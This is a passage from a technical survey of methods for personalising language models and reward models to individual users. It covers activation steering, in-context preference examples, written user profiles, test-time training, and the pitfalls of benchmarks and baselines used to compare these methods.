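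π_with^(1 + c) / π_without^c

Amulet usually worked best with 40 to 80 rounds. With the settings from the experiments, c works out to between four and five after that many rounds, so the instruction's effect on a token's log-probability is five to six times its normal size. A general reward model scored Amulet highest in 75% of 64 combinations of model, dataset and preference. Too many rounds made the replies worse, as expected, since c keeps growing. The user must also be able to put the preference into words.

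FleetPilot needs neither an instruction nor preference pairs. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet Pilot*, use only a record of past requests and the user's own responses to them, such as articles and the headlines that the user gave them. The method changes the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on to each other:

1. For each past request, the model processes the request and the user's response twice. One prompt includes related items from this user's history, and the other includes items from other people's.
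2. The system subtracts the second set of activations from the first, after averaging each over the tokens of the response. It does this at two points within a layer and stores both differences.
3. When a new request arrives, the system finds the past requests most similar to it and averages their stored differences.
4. It adds these averages to the activations at the same two points while the model writes. The prompt still includes some of the user's history.

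The request and the response are identical in both passes, so the difference comes from the history in the prompt. That difference may not reflect the user's taste, because the history's topic, length and factual content can also affect it, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. Using another user's stored differences would be a good test of how much of the effect is personal.

| Task | History in the prompt only (best setting) | Best competing method | FleetPilot |
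| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.182 |
| Paper abstracts (ROUGE-1) | 0.377 | 0.395 | 0.399 |
| Choosing a web function | 84.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |

FleetPilot makes worthwhile gains over putting the user's history in the prompt, but only small gains over the best competing method. For headlines, that method trains a separate adapter for each user, which takes about 18 megabytes of storage. FleetPilot needs less than one megabyte and no training, and it increased the time to write a reply by 6% to 16%. For the other two tasks, the best competitor is a simpler method of steering activations.

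FleetPilot also worked with very little history. With about six past abstracts per user, it scored 0.392 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.376 for the per-user adapters. A simpler steering method scored 0.391, and slightly beat FleetPilot on ROUGE-L at every amount of history short of the full record. So for users with few past texts, there is good evidence for steering activations, but not for preferring FleetPilot's more elaborate method.

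## Put the user's history or profile in the prompt

FleetPilot derives its steering signal from a prompt that contains the user's history. A developer can also use such a prompt directly, without steering the model's activations. The simplest way is to copy some of the user's past preference pairs into the prompt, mark each reply as chosen or rejected, and add the new request. A policy can then write a reply for this user, or a reward model can score one. This in-context learning changes no parameters, so a new choice takes effect as soon as it enters the prompt.

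### Which past choices to show

A long history may not fit in the prompt, so the system has to select from it. It can draw pairs at random or retrieve the ones most similar to the new request. Some systems measure similarity by counting shared words, giving rare words more weight, and others turn each text into a vector and look for the closest ones. Random pairs give a broad picture of the user's taste, while retrieved pairs are more likely to bear on the request. But retrieval can miss a habit that shows up elsewhere. If someone asks for help with a cover letter, it will find their earlier job applications but not the twenty requests for recipes and travel plans where they always picked the shorter reply.

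Even a few pairs make a long prompt. In *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), four pairs took up about 3,000 tokens.

The benefit depends on the model and the task. When Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B judge which reply a user preferred, adding the user's past choices raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 56.2% on PRISM. On Chatbot Arena, a public collection of conversations in which people compare replies from two anonymous models, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 58.5%.

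Results for writing replies vary much more. Chen and colleagues put users' past choices in the prompts of eight language models and had GPT-4o compare the resulting replies with those the same model wrote without the choices. When simulated users wanted explanations suited to their level of education, the replies written with past choices won 79% of comparisons for DeepSeek-R1 but only 27% for Llama 3.2 1B. On open-ended questions from users with detailed personas, they won only 14% for Claude 4 Sonnet. One possible reason for the low win rates is that models copy the length of their examples, and many replies in these datasets are shorter than what the models normally write.

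### Training a model to learn from examples

A model can also practise inferring taste from a few choices. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation), train on examples that each contain several pairs from one user in the prompt, followed by another pair from the same user. The loss on that last pair is

(h − 1/(2β))², where h = ln[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − ln[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

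This loss, called IPO, aims for a fixed gap between the two replies, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The choice between them hardly affected the results. More importantly, all users share one set of parameters, so the model can fit users with conflicting preferences only by learning from the examples in the prompt.

Collecting choices from enough real people would be slow, so Singh and colleagues generated more than a million from simulated users. To vary the replies, they had a language model list several viewpoints on a question and answer from each. This and the use of several different models cut the average similarity between replies to the same question from 0.94 to 0.71.

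The simulated choices also had to be consistent. If a persona doesn't mention diet, the labelling model might pick vegan recipes for that user in one pair and a steakhouse in another. When a persona left a choice open, GPT-4o picked a reply at random and added a detail to the persona that would lead to the same decision next time. The average uncertainty of the labels dropped from 0.64 nats to 0.13, where a coin toss would be 0.69. Singh and colleagues also labelled every pair in both orders and discarded pairs where the order changed the answer.

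On new simulated users with detailed personas, FSPO's replies beat those of the original Llama 3.2 3B in 82.6% of comparisons. The original model won 63.2% when it received the same kind of examples in its prompt. Another version of FSPO writes a description of the user before it replies. Training rewards descriptions that are close to the user's true persona, which is possible because the researchers wrote the personas. This version won 90.3%, almost as much as the original model did when it was given the true persona (90.9%).

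Some of the gain doesn't come from personalisation, though. A model listed only as "IPO", presumably trained with the same loss but without any user's examples, had a win rate of 72.4%.

Singh and colleagues also tested FSPO with 50 people, evenly split across genders and continents. Each participant first chose between pairs of replies, and these choices became the examples in the prompt. They then compared FSPO's replies to new questions with a baseline's. FSPO won 68% of comparisons with the original model and 72% of those with a model fine-tuned on the varied replies. This study leaves the same question open, because neither baseline had FSPO's preference training and participants may have liked its replies partly for reasons unrelated to their own choices. The results are also limited to 11 questions about everyday recommendations, such as hobbies and travel, which avoided political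 and moral values.

### Whether the model uses the labels

A model can benefit from a user's past choices only if its predictions depend on which replies the user chose. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained small reward models that took four of a user's pairs of replies as input, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of those pairs. In cases where the model had been right and the swap implied the opposite answer, 86% of predictions stayed the same, although all of them should have changed.

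The models did use the examples in some way. On the two-user version of UltraFeedback-P, adding them raised one model's accuracy on its training pairs from 48% to 97%, but it was right on only 53% of new pairs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned shortcuts, such as associating certain past questions with certain answers. Explicitly telling the models to pay attention to the labels raised accuracy by less than a point on the two-user version and lowered it by almost two points on the four-user version.

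These models had only 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may read the labels better.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, P-TTT (preference-aligned test-time training), moves the user's choices out of the prompt and into a small part of the model's parameters. For each of the user's pairs, it makes the update

W ← W + η · v · (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

Here W is a matrix in one of the model's layers, k is the layer's internal representation of a complete reply, v is a direction linked to high scores, and η sets the size of the step. The formula gives the update directly, without backpropagation. With a single adapted layer, a new reply's score rises if its representation is closer to those of the chosen replies than to those of the rejected ones. Suppose its similarity is 0.7 to a chosen reply and 0.4 to the rejected one. The correction is then proportional to 0.3. Swapping the labels makes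 it −0.3, because the labels set the sign of the correction.

This is close to giving each user a separate linear scorer and training it for one step, much as MRM does with its few weights. But P-TTT adjusts thousands of numbers per user, and it trains the rest of the model beforehand to make that one step useful.

With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, P-TTT scored 75.4% on the two-user dataset, 64.0% on the four-user one and 61.3% on PersonalLLM. The best competing methods scored 69.6%, 60.5% and 58.2%. P-TTT was also about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the pairs in the prompt. All the users were simulated, and on the first two datasets the test users were of the same types as the training users, so it is still unclear whether one update works for people with unfamiliar tastes.

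### Writing a profile and checking it

A written profile can be much shorter than the choices behind it, and the user can read it. But choices come without reasons. Someone who picked a short, funny reply may have liked the length, the joke or the facts. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* introduces a method that proposes reasons and tests them:

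1. A language model reads one of the user's past requests and the two replies, explains which reply this user might prefer, and predicts the choice. The system discards the explanation if the prediction is wrong.
2. The system repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's choices. It keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some other choices by the same user.
3. The language model writes a persona based on those explanations.
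4. With the persona in the prompt, the system searches again, this time for the past choices that work best as examples.

The final prompt contains the persona and the selected examples. The check in step 2 is weak for users with little data. The median Chatbot Arena user in these experiments has seven pairs. If three are used for the test, a set of explanations no better than guessing has a one in eight chance of getting all three right, and there is a 74% chance that at least one of ten such sets will.

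For large models, the examples seem to matter more than the persona. On Chatbot Arena, Llama 3.3 70B predicted 56.7% of choices without any information about the user, 53.7% with the persona alone, and 62.0% with the examples alone. Adding the persona to the examples made no difference. With Llama 3.1 8B, a persona-writing prompt tuned on the larger model helped more, and the persona alone raised accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2%. The margins of error are about four points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

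### Training the model that writes the profile

*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLUS, which, unlike SynthesizeMe, trains the language model that describes the user. This summariser writes a short text about the user, and a reward model reads that text together with each reply. Training alternates between the two models. The reward model learns to predict choices from the current summaries, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The summariser then learns, by reinforcement learning, to write summaries that help predict what the user picks. Its reward is the log-probability that the reward model gives to the user's recorded choice.

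In one example from a dataset about pets, an untrained summariser wrote that a cat lover prefers short, factual information, whereas the trained one wrote that this user wants to read about cats, not dogs.

The table shows Nam and colleagues' results with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model. The last column shows how models trained on users who prefer cats or dogs performed on users choosing between birds and rabbits.

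| Information about the user | UltraFeedback-P, two types | UltraFeedback-P, four types | New animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (global reward model) | 58.1% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 59.6% | 57.2% | 72.5% |
| Summary by an untrained summariser | 59.9% | 56.9% | 85.8% |
| PLUS summary | 69.4% | 62.1% | 93.7% |
| The user's true preference, in words | 69.1% | 70.6% | 100% |

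Training mattered more than the size of the summariser. When GPT-4o wrote the summaries for a larger reward model, accuracy with two user types was only 59.3%. VPL, which uses a learned vector instead of text, scored 44.8% on the new animals, so text transferred much better to an unfamiliar subject.

Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce gains this large. With a reward model of the same size, PLUS scored 51.8% on the two-user dataset and the global model scored 49.9%. They gave each method only four past choices, and the global model's lower score suggests that they also used different pairs. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that joint training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

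PLUS scored 62.9% on the real choices in PRISM for people in the training data, compared with 59.8% for the global model and 60.4% for VPL. PLUS, VPL and in-context learning all did poorly for new users.

Nam and colleagues nevertheless report that PLUS summaries improved GPT-4o's replies to new users. They took 308 PRISM participants who weren't in the training data, sampled two prompts for each, and had GPT-4o reply with and without the summary. The personalised replies won 72% to 28% with GPT-4o, and 69% to 31% with GPT-4.1.

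Nam and colleagues scored the replies with a reward model rather than asking the participants or a panel of other people to judge them. They trained the model to take into account participants' survey answers about the qualities they value. The result therefore shows that the summaries raised the replies' scores from this model, but a summary of some other participant might have done the same.

### Text as the link between inferring and writing

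POPI uses one language model to infer what a user wants from their history and summarise it in a short text. A second model writes the reply from the request and this summary, without seeing the history. To train the first model, Chen and colleagues sample several summaries for each user and reward those that lower the second model's DPO loss on that user's preference pairs. The second model is frozen during this stage and can be fine-tuned afterwards.

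The table gives win rates over the same model without personalisation. A frozen Llama 3.2 3B generated the responses. Numbers in brackets are the average length of the added text in tokens. The three tasks come from Singh and colleagues. GPT-4o judged the responses and was given each simulated user's true persona.

| Text in the prompt | Explanations by education level | Reviews by tone and length | Open questions from detailed personas |
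| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past choices | 49.3% (3,175) | 53.5% (3,049) | 35.3% (3,021) |
| Summary by an untrained model | 47.4% (536) | 57.7% (535) | 39.4% (529) |
| POPI summary | 63.8% (53) | 81.0% (321) | 55.4% (200) |

Fine-tuning the writer raised POPI's result on the last task to 70.1%. Fine-tuning on raw past choices, roughly as FSPO does, gave only 38.7%, although Singh and colleagues report 82.6% on the same task. Chen and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples per task, far fewer than in FSPO's full dataset, so raw choices may need more training to become useful.

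Because the summaries are ordinary text, other models can use them without training. Across eight frozen models, the average win rate with summaries was 70.8% on explanations and 79.9% on reviews, compared with about 63% on both tasks with the raw choices. On the persona task, the average with summaries was only 52.6%, and they made Claude 4 Sonnet's replies worse, with a win rate of 37.6%. Strong models sometimes did better with the raw choices. On explanations, DeepSeek-R1 won 79.4% of comparisons with the raw choices and 70.9% with POPI's summaries.

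Shortening the history also loses detail that a trained model could have used. On AlignX, a large dataset of forum discussions, a model fine-tuned on users' mixed histories ranked 74.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.1% for POPI. When the history consisted of texts the user had written, the figures were 57.4% and 54.5%. POPI used about eight to nine times fewer tokens in these two tests, so a service with many requests might still accept the lower accuracy.

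### Writing out the scoring criteria

PLUS and POPI write one summary for each user. P-GenRM instead writes a new persona and a weighted list of criteria for every request, scores the candidate replies against the list, and gives its reasons.

Zhang and colleagues train their evaluator in three stages. First, it learns from good evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for ranking the chosen reply first, with a smaller reward if another language model finds that its criteria cover the user's stated preferences. The final stage adds more and more pairs of replies that are hard to tell apart.

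The 8B version scored 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 69.8% and 62.8% for a reward model that reads SynthesizeMe's prompts. The average gain across both datasets and two model sizes was 2.3 points. The standard errors on Chatbot Arena are around two points, so the evidence is clearer on PRISM.

P-GenRM can also use more computation on each judgement. It writes several sets of criteria for the user and averages the resulting scores. Then it finds users with similar personas, scores the replies by those users' preferences, and adds the average of those scores to the first average. With 16 sets for the user and eight similar users, accuracy rose by about three points, to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM.

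Most of this gain doesn't require other users. With 32 sets of the user's own criteria and no borrowing, the scores were 75.6% and 67.7%. Borrowing from similar users reaches that level with fewer evaluations, but relying on them too much lowers the scores. Using similar users alone gave 66.9% and 57.7%, well below P-GenRM's ordinary scores, and going from eight similar users to 16 lowered the scores by about three points on each dataset. The formula gives the group of similar users the same weight as the user, whatever the group's size, so adding more brings in people who are less like the user without reducing the group's influence.

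### Keeping only what the request needs

Profiles grow as an assistant learns more about a user, and much of the text is irrelevant to the next request. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignXada, which rewrites a long profile for each type of task, following a written rule about what to keep, what to compress and which mistakes to avoid. The system develops this rule without changing any model's parameters. A language model uses the rule to rewrite the profiles for 20 example tasks, a second model attempts the tasks with the rewritten profiles, and the first revises the rule after seeing the failures. After five rounds, the system keeps the version of the rule that worked best on a separate set of users.

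Liu and colleagues tested 13 tasks with three models. The rewritten profiles had 22.8% as many tokens as the originals, and results improved in 33 of the 39 combinations of task and model, with an average gain of 3.8 points across all 39. Retrieving the eight passages that shared the most important words with the request gave a text about as long as the rewritten profile, but scores were 3.5 points lower on average than with the full profile. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy on professional emails was 46.7% with the full profile, 35.8% with retrieved passages and 59.2% with the rewritten profile. Retrieval may miss a passage about how someone handles disagreement because it never mentions email, even though it could help the model write one.

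The main test exaggerates the problem because each profile merges the histories of two people from different datasets, so much of it is irrelevant. When Liu and colleagues tested the two datasets separately, the average gains were 1.3 and 1.7 points, and the rewritten profiles kept 41% and 48% of the tokens.

The original profiles supported 97.5% of the statements in the rewritten versions, but they contained only 34% of the evidence needed for the tasks. The rewritten versions contained 30%. Most of the evidence was lost when a model first summarised the user's history, and later selection can't recover it.

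*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) selects what to put in the prompt from a questionnaire instead of the user's history. The study took 152 profiles from a survey of 959 Americans, each with scores for 19 values such as security, achievement and tradition. Scores are relative to the person's own average, so values that matter less to them than average have negative scores. When a user asks for advice, a language model rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this rating by the user's score and puts the two values with the highest results in the prompt, along with up to two relevant values that matter little to the user.

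For example, suppose a question about a job offer gets relevance ratings of 0.5 for security and 1 for both achievement and tradition, and the user scores 1.2 on security, 0.8 on achievement and −0.5 on tradition. Multiplying each rating by the matching score gives 0.6, 0.8 and −0.5. The prompt then includes an instruction to favour achievement and security and to give less weight to tradition.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the user's values and those expressed in the advice was 0.131 without personalisation, 0.292 with the full profile and 0.372 with the selected values. Demographic information barely raised it, to 0.133. Adding a separately trained adapter for each selected value raised the correlation to 0.522, but a language model's rating of the advice's logic fell from 4.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Human ratings fell less, from 4.1 to 3.9. Correlations were lower for users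 whose main values were power or achievement than for most others, perhaps because the model's default advice tends to favour caution and care for others.

The selected prompt may do better than the full profile because it is shorter or because it tells the model which values to play down. Removing that instruction made the match worse. The evaluation covers only the values that the selection step marked as relevant. Human readers noticed a small change, rating the presence of those values at 4.62 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.44 for unpersonalised advice. The study measured whether advice matched a person's values, but not whether the person found it more useful.

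### Stored memories, and errors that users can correct

Assistants such as ChatGPT keep a written memory of the user. *SynthesizeMe!* tests an imitation of this memory: a language model notes one to five insights after each conversation, and the next prompt includes the whole list. On Chatbot Arena, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at predicting which reply a user would prefer from 53.7% to 58.1%. The 70B model gained less than a point, and the 3B model did two points worse. On PRISM, no model gained more than 1.4 points. These results suggest that a growing list of insights isn't enough to predict someone's preferences, though they don't measure how well ChatGPT's own memory works.

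Users can also write standing instructions, so the system doesn't have to infer their preferences. When Zhang and colleagues gave o3 the instructions that PRISM's participants had written, its accuracy in predicting a sample of their choices rose from 62.4% to 64.2%. A persona that o3 inferred from each user's history did about as well, at 64.0%. Using the instructions and persona together with participants' ratings of the qualities they value gave 66.2%, so developers have reason to collect stated preferences even if the system already infers some.

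Text also makes it easier to change models. In the SynthesizeMe experiments, GPT-4o-mini predicted choices better with prompts that the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B had produced. Vectors and soft tokens work only with the model that learned them, so a service that replaces its model has to learn them again for every user.

Users can spot and delete a false statement in their profile, but they may not notice a vague one. PRISM's participants had described in a sentence or two what they wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether personas written by Llama 3.3 70B matched those descriptions. It found a strong match for 56% of users, and for about 47% when the personas belonged to other, randomly chosen users. A profile that says the user likes clear, well-structured answers will look right to almost anyone, so a user's approval is weak evidence that the profile is specific to them.

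## Compare how well the methods predict choices

A user may approve a profile that would fit almost anybody, so researchers usually test whether a personalised model can predict choices it hasn't seen. They compare reward models by ranking accuracy on held-out pairs. The results depend heavily on the test setup. On PRISM, for example, LoRe beat the global reward model by ten points in one study and lost to it by one point in another.

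### The usual protocol

Bose and colleagues used a procedure that *One Adapts to Any* later repeated:

1. Divide the people at random into seen and unseen users.
2. Divide each person's pairs into a learning set and a test set.
3. Train the shared parts of the model on the seen users' learning sets, along with any parameters that belong to those users.
4. Freeze the shared parts and adapt the model to each unseen user with that user's learning set.
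5. Calculate the accuracy on each person's test set, then average over people.
6. Repeat the experiment with new random divisions. Both studies used 20.

Step 2 needs care where people rated several replies to the same prompt. Four rated replies make six pairs, and if these are split between the training and test sets, a model can score well by remembering the replies. Putting each whole conversation in only one of the sets avoids this.

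Many studies also vary how many pairs the methods learn from for each unseen user. In Bose and colleagues' tests, LoRe improved steadily with more pairs, while VPL and PAL barely changed. In *One Adapts to Any*, however, all the methods improved, and VPL did better than LoRe when pairs were scarce.

### The baselines a fair test needs

Each of these baselines tests a different explanation for a good score:

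| Baseline | What it means if the personalised model does no better |
| --- | --- |
| An untouched reward model | Training on this dataset added nothing |
| A global reward model trained on the same pairs | The model learned only what these users have in common |
| A user-embedding reward model | One learned vector per user works as well as the method's special structure |
| One model per user | Other people's choices don't help |
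| The user's past choices in the prompt | The user's data didn't need a specially trained model |

Few studies include them all:

| Study | Untouched model | Global model | User embedding | One model per user | Past choices in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bose and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| *One Adapts to Any* | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues (P-TTT) | No | Yes | No | Speed only | Yes |
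| Choi and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | On predicted choices only | No |
| *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* | Yes, as a judge | Yes, with extra data | No | No | Yes |

Four of the five comparisons omit the plain user embedding, although it is the obvious baseline for any more elaborate method. Choi and colleagues included it. When every simulated user supplied the same number of choices, VPL and PAL scored within about 1.5 points of the plain embedding for seen users, sometimes above it and sometimes below. CoPL beat it by about two points with two user types and five points with four. This is good evidence that CoPL's graph helps on this dataset, but not that VPL's encoder or PAL's prototypes do.

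Choi and colleagues also estimated how much personalisation could improve predictions by training a separate model for each user type on all the labels. With two types and the smaller language model, these models scored 64.5%, 2.7 points above the global model, so CoPL's two-point gain was most of the estimated possible gain. With the larger language model, the separate models scored 66.8% and CoPL achieved only 40% of the possible gain. The estimate isn't a strict upper limit, because with four types CoPL scored higher than the separate models (62.6% against 61.5%).

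Differences in model size can also make a comparison unfair. In Bose and colleagues' tests, the global model was a single linear layer with 4,096 parameters, while VPL used a two-layer network with about 2.4 million. If VPL predicts choices less accurately, the cause may be its way of personalising or the larger network, which can overfit. Testing a global model with the same two-layer network would help show which.

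The studies also differ in how they tuned the methods. Bose and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the number of shared functions for LoRe and the number of prototypes for PAL. They otherwise kept the original settings of VPL and PAL, though the developers of those methods may not have had these datasets in mind. The SynthesizeMe researchers instead tuned every method on a separate group of users.

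### LoRe's results

All the methods in Bose and colleagues' comparison use the same frozen features from a pretrained reward model, so no method benefits from a better language model. On PersonalLLM, each seen user supplied 45 pairs and each unseen user supplied nine. On Reddit TL;DR, each unseen user supplied 50. The table gives accuracy for unseen users.

| Dataset | Untouched model | Global model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
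| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 76.1% | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 77.8% | 87.2% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse | 83.7% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| TL;DR, 100 pairs per seen user | 57.3% | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| TL;DR, 150 pairs per seen user | 57.3% | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
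| PRISM | 57.3% | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

For the most diverse PersonalLLM users, training a single global model on the dataset raised accuracy ten points above the original model's, and LoRe added another seven. For the least diverse users, LoRe's lead over the global model shrank to three points, as expected if the lead comes from differences between people.

These simulated users suit LoRe unusually well, because they score replies by the kind of weighted sum that LoRe assumes. With ten or more shared functions, LoRe only has to use the frozen features to reproduce the ten reward models behind those scores. Real users' preferences may not follow a weighted sum. Suppose two shared functions give reply A scores of 3 and 3, reply B scores of 6 and 0, and reply C scores of 0 and 6. Someone who wants a bit of both qualities prefers A to B and to C. With weights w and 1 − w, A scores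 3, B scores 6w and C scores 6(1 − w). The scores of B and C average 3 whatever the weights, so A can't beat both. To predict this person's choices, LoRe would need a third function that rewards balance. A simulation that included such users would be a harder test.

The TL;DR choices come from real people. LoRe's lead over the global model on TL;DR fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each seen user supplied 150 pairs instead of 100. The global model improved by more than four points and LoRe by only half a point, so part of the 6.2-point lead may have come from the global model having too little data.

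The most surprising result was on PRISM, where LoRe removed about a quarter of the global model's errors even though unseen users supplied fewer than four pairs each on average. LoRe scored 71.0% for both seen and unseen users. PAL's score fell from 70.8% for seen users to 59.0% for unseen ones, which looks like ordinary overfitting.

### Where later results agree

*One Adapts to Any* tested the same methods on the same two collections of real choices. The table compares its results for unseen users with the earlier results. The TL;DR figures are for 150 pairs per seen user.

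| Model | PRISM, Bose and colleagues | PRISM, *One Adapts to Any* | TL;DR, Bose and colleagues | TL;DR, *One Adapts to Any* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched | 57.3% | 59.5% | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| Global | 61.0% | 64.2% | 64.3% | 68.2% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 64.0% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% | 66.7% | 68.8% |

The untouched model in the first row wasn't trained on these datasets, yet its accuracy on TL;DR differs by five points between the two studies. The studies must have used different test pairs, text formatting or versions of the reward model. Percentages from different papers therefore aren't comparable, even when the dataset has the same name. Differences between methods within one study are more informative.

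By that measure, VPL and PAL did worse than the global model in all four columns. LoRe did best of these five on TL;DR in both studies, beating the global model by 2.4 points in one and 0.6 in the other. The two studies disagree about LoRe on PRISM. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* also found LoRe below the global model there, so I wouldn't rely on the ten-point gain.

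*One Adapts to Any* also tested GPO (group preference optimisation), a small transformer that takes vectors of a user's past pairs as input and predicts the next choice. For unseen PRISM users, GPO matched the global model at 64.2%, and a reward model fine-tuned with SynthesizeMe's prompts scored 64.5%, second only to MRM.

The results on PersonalLLM differ even more. In the VRF experiments, LoRe scored slightly below the global model for the most diverse users, although this dataset fits LoRe's assumptions best. Wang and colleagues used much smaller language models and four past choices per user. Their global model scored 49% to 50%, VPL 50%, and MRM 57% to 58%. Either their test pairs split users evenly, or the small global model failed to learn what most users like. Testing an untouched reward model would have helped to show which. If it had scored 76%, as it did for Bose and colleagues,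 users would have agreed on many of the pairs, and a global model could have learned from that agreement.

Wang and colleagues' results support MRM more strongly than the results on real choices do. On the two-user version of UltraFeedback-P, MRM beat putting past choices in the prompt by 16 to 19 points. With four users, putting past choices in the prompt did better with the 0.5-billion-parameter language model (60.5% against 59.4%), but MRM did better with the 1-billion-parameter one (62.3% against 60.1%).

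### Different methods under the same name

Researchers often have to change a method to run it on their data, so "VPL" and "PAL" don't always mean the same thing:

| Study | VPL | PAL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bose and colleagues | A two-layer network on frozen features | Learned weights for each user, with 2 to 50 prototypes |
| Choi and colleagues | A fine-tuned language model with a larger adapter than CoPL's | The distance version with ten prototypes, and 50 gradient steps for a new user |
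| *SynthesizeMe!* | A fine-tuned language model, with no random draw at test time | The inner product of a reply's vector and the user's ideal point |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | A profile in words, with no policy stage | A network that predicts the weights from five recent posts |

*Personalized RewardBench* makes the largest changes. Its dataset has one question per user and no record of earlier choices, so VPL's encoder can't infer a user's taste in the usual way. The adapted version instead adds a description of the user to the text that a frozen language model encodes. For PAL, a shared network predicts the user's weights from the profile.

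Dropping VPL's policy stage has little effect on ranking accuracy, because only the reward model scores the pairs. Losing the user's choices matters much more, because both methods were designed to learn from them, while this test measures how well the methods use a written profile.

The results also depended on the underlying language model. On lifestyle questions without a profile, the adapted VPL scored higher than the global model with an 8-billion-parameter language model (67.3% against 57.5%), but lower with a 3-billion-parameter one (56.7% against 71.2%). The global baseline is also unclear, because the appendix describes its version without a persona as still receiving some profile text. A low score for "VPL" or "PAL" here is weak evidence against the original methods.

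### Two benchmarks with similar names

PersonalRewardBench, from the SynthesizeMe experiments, contains real people's choices from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The researchers started with every pair they could form from PRISM's rated replies, except those with ratings less than 10% apart. They then applied three filters to both collections:

1. Keep people with at least five preference pairs.
2. Keep requests that GPT-4o-mini rates as open to personalisation.
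3. Keep pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagree.

This left 131 of Chatbot Arena's 13,383 users, with 1,338 pairs, and 723 PRISM users, with 16,705 pairs. The remaining Chatbot Arena users, about 1% of the original group, came back often enough to make several choices, so they may not be typical.

The third filter makes the benchmark hard for language-model judges by design. But judges can disagree even when users' preferences don't differ. They may disagree because the two replies are equally good, in which case a user's choice is close to random.

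A global reward model did surprisingly well on these supposedly contested pairs:

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global reward model | 68–71% | 62–64% |
| VPL | 55–57% | 58% |
| PAL | 57–61% | 54–57% |
| GPO | 54–58% | 55–56% |

(The ranges cover language models of different sizes.) However, the global model had the advantage of more training data. It doesn't need past choices from each test user, so it trained on the unfiltered collections. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the extra data. The advantage is realistic, since a developer may well have more anonymous choices than personal histories. But comparing the methods alone would also require a global model trained only on the filtered pairs.

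*Personalized RewardBench* uses generated replies instead of recorded user choices. It takes 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, a collection of personal questions, each with a list of points the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that covers these points and another that avoids them, and the benchmark treats the first as the user's choice. The best off-the-shelf model scored 75.9% in its strongest subject area. Gemini scored between 97.8% and 99.1% when given the list of points, so the labels are clear once a model has the list.

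Human annotators gave the chosen replies between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 for covering the user's points and the rejected ones between 1.4 and 1.5. The rejected replies also had somewhat lower average ratings for helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of" could tell the two kinds of reply apart up to 65% of the time. A model could therefore score well above 50% on this benchmark without having learned anything about the user.

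### Which pairs, and how many

Removing pairs on which users agree can change the results more than changing the method does. Wang and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both report results on a two-user version of UltraFeedback-P, but the global model scored about 50% in the first study and 61.8% in the second. Choi and colleagues built their version from the four-user dataset, so it still contains many pairs on which the two types of user agree. Their global model was right on 74.5% of these pairs but did no better than guessing on the rest. Reporting accuracy separately for agreed and contested pairs avoids this problem.

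The small number of test pairs per person also limits how precisely accuracy can be measured. In Bose and colleagues' version of PRISM, each person has about four, so an individual's accuracy can usually only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If the model's true accuracy for someone is 65%, the standard error of the measured figure is about 24 points. The standard error of the average over 643 people is about one point, so the average is fairly reliable even though the individual scores aren't.

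Published margins of error may leave out part of the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues report the variation in accuracy between three training runs, about half a point for P-TTT on the two-user dataset with the smaller model. That test had 832 pairs, so randomly selecting pairs would alone give a standard error of 1.5 points. It also had only two simulated users, and more pairs from them wouldn't show how well the method would work for other users. The 20 divisions of TL;DR have a similar limit, because they reuse the same 40 annotators.

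Comparing two models pair by pair can reveal smaller differences than comparing their overall accuracies. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 test pairs, and the first model is right on 60 of these. It then leads by two percentage points, with a standard error of one point. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about two points and make the lead look like noise. If each person supplied many pairs, the standard error should be estimated by resampling people rather than pairs, since one person's choices tend to be similar.

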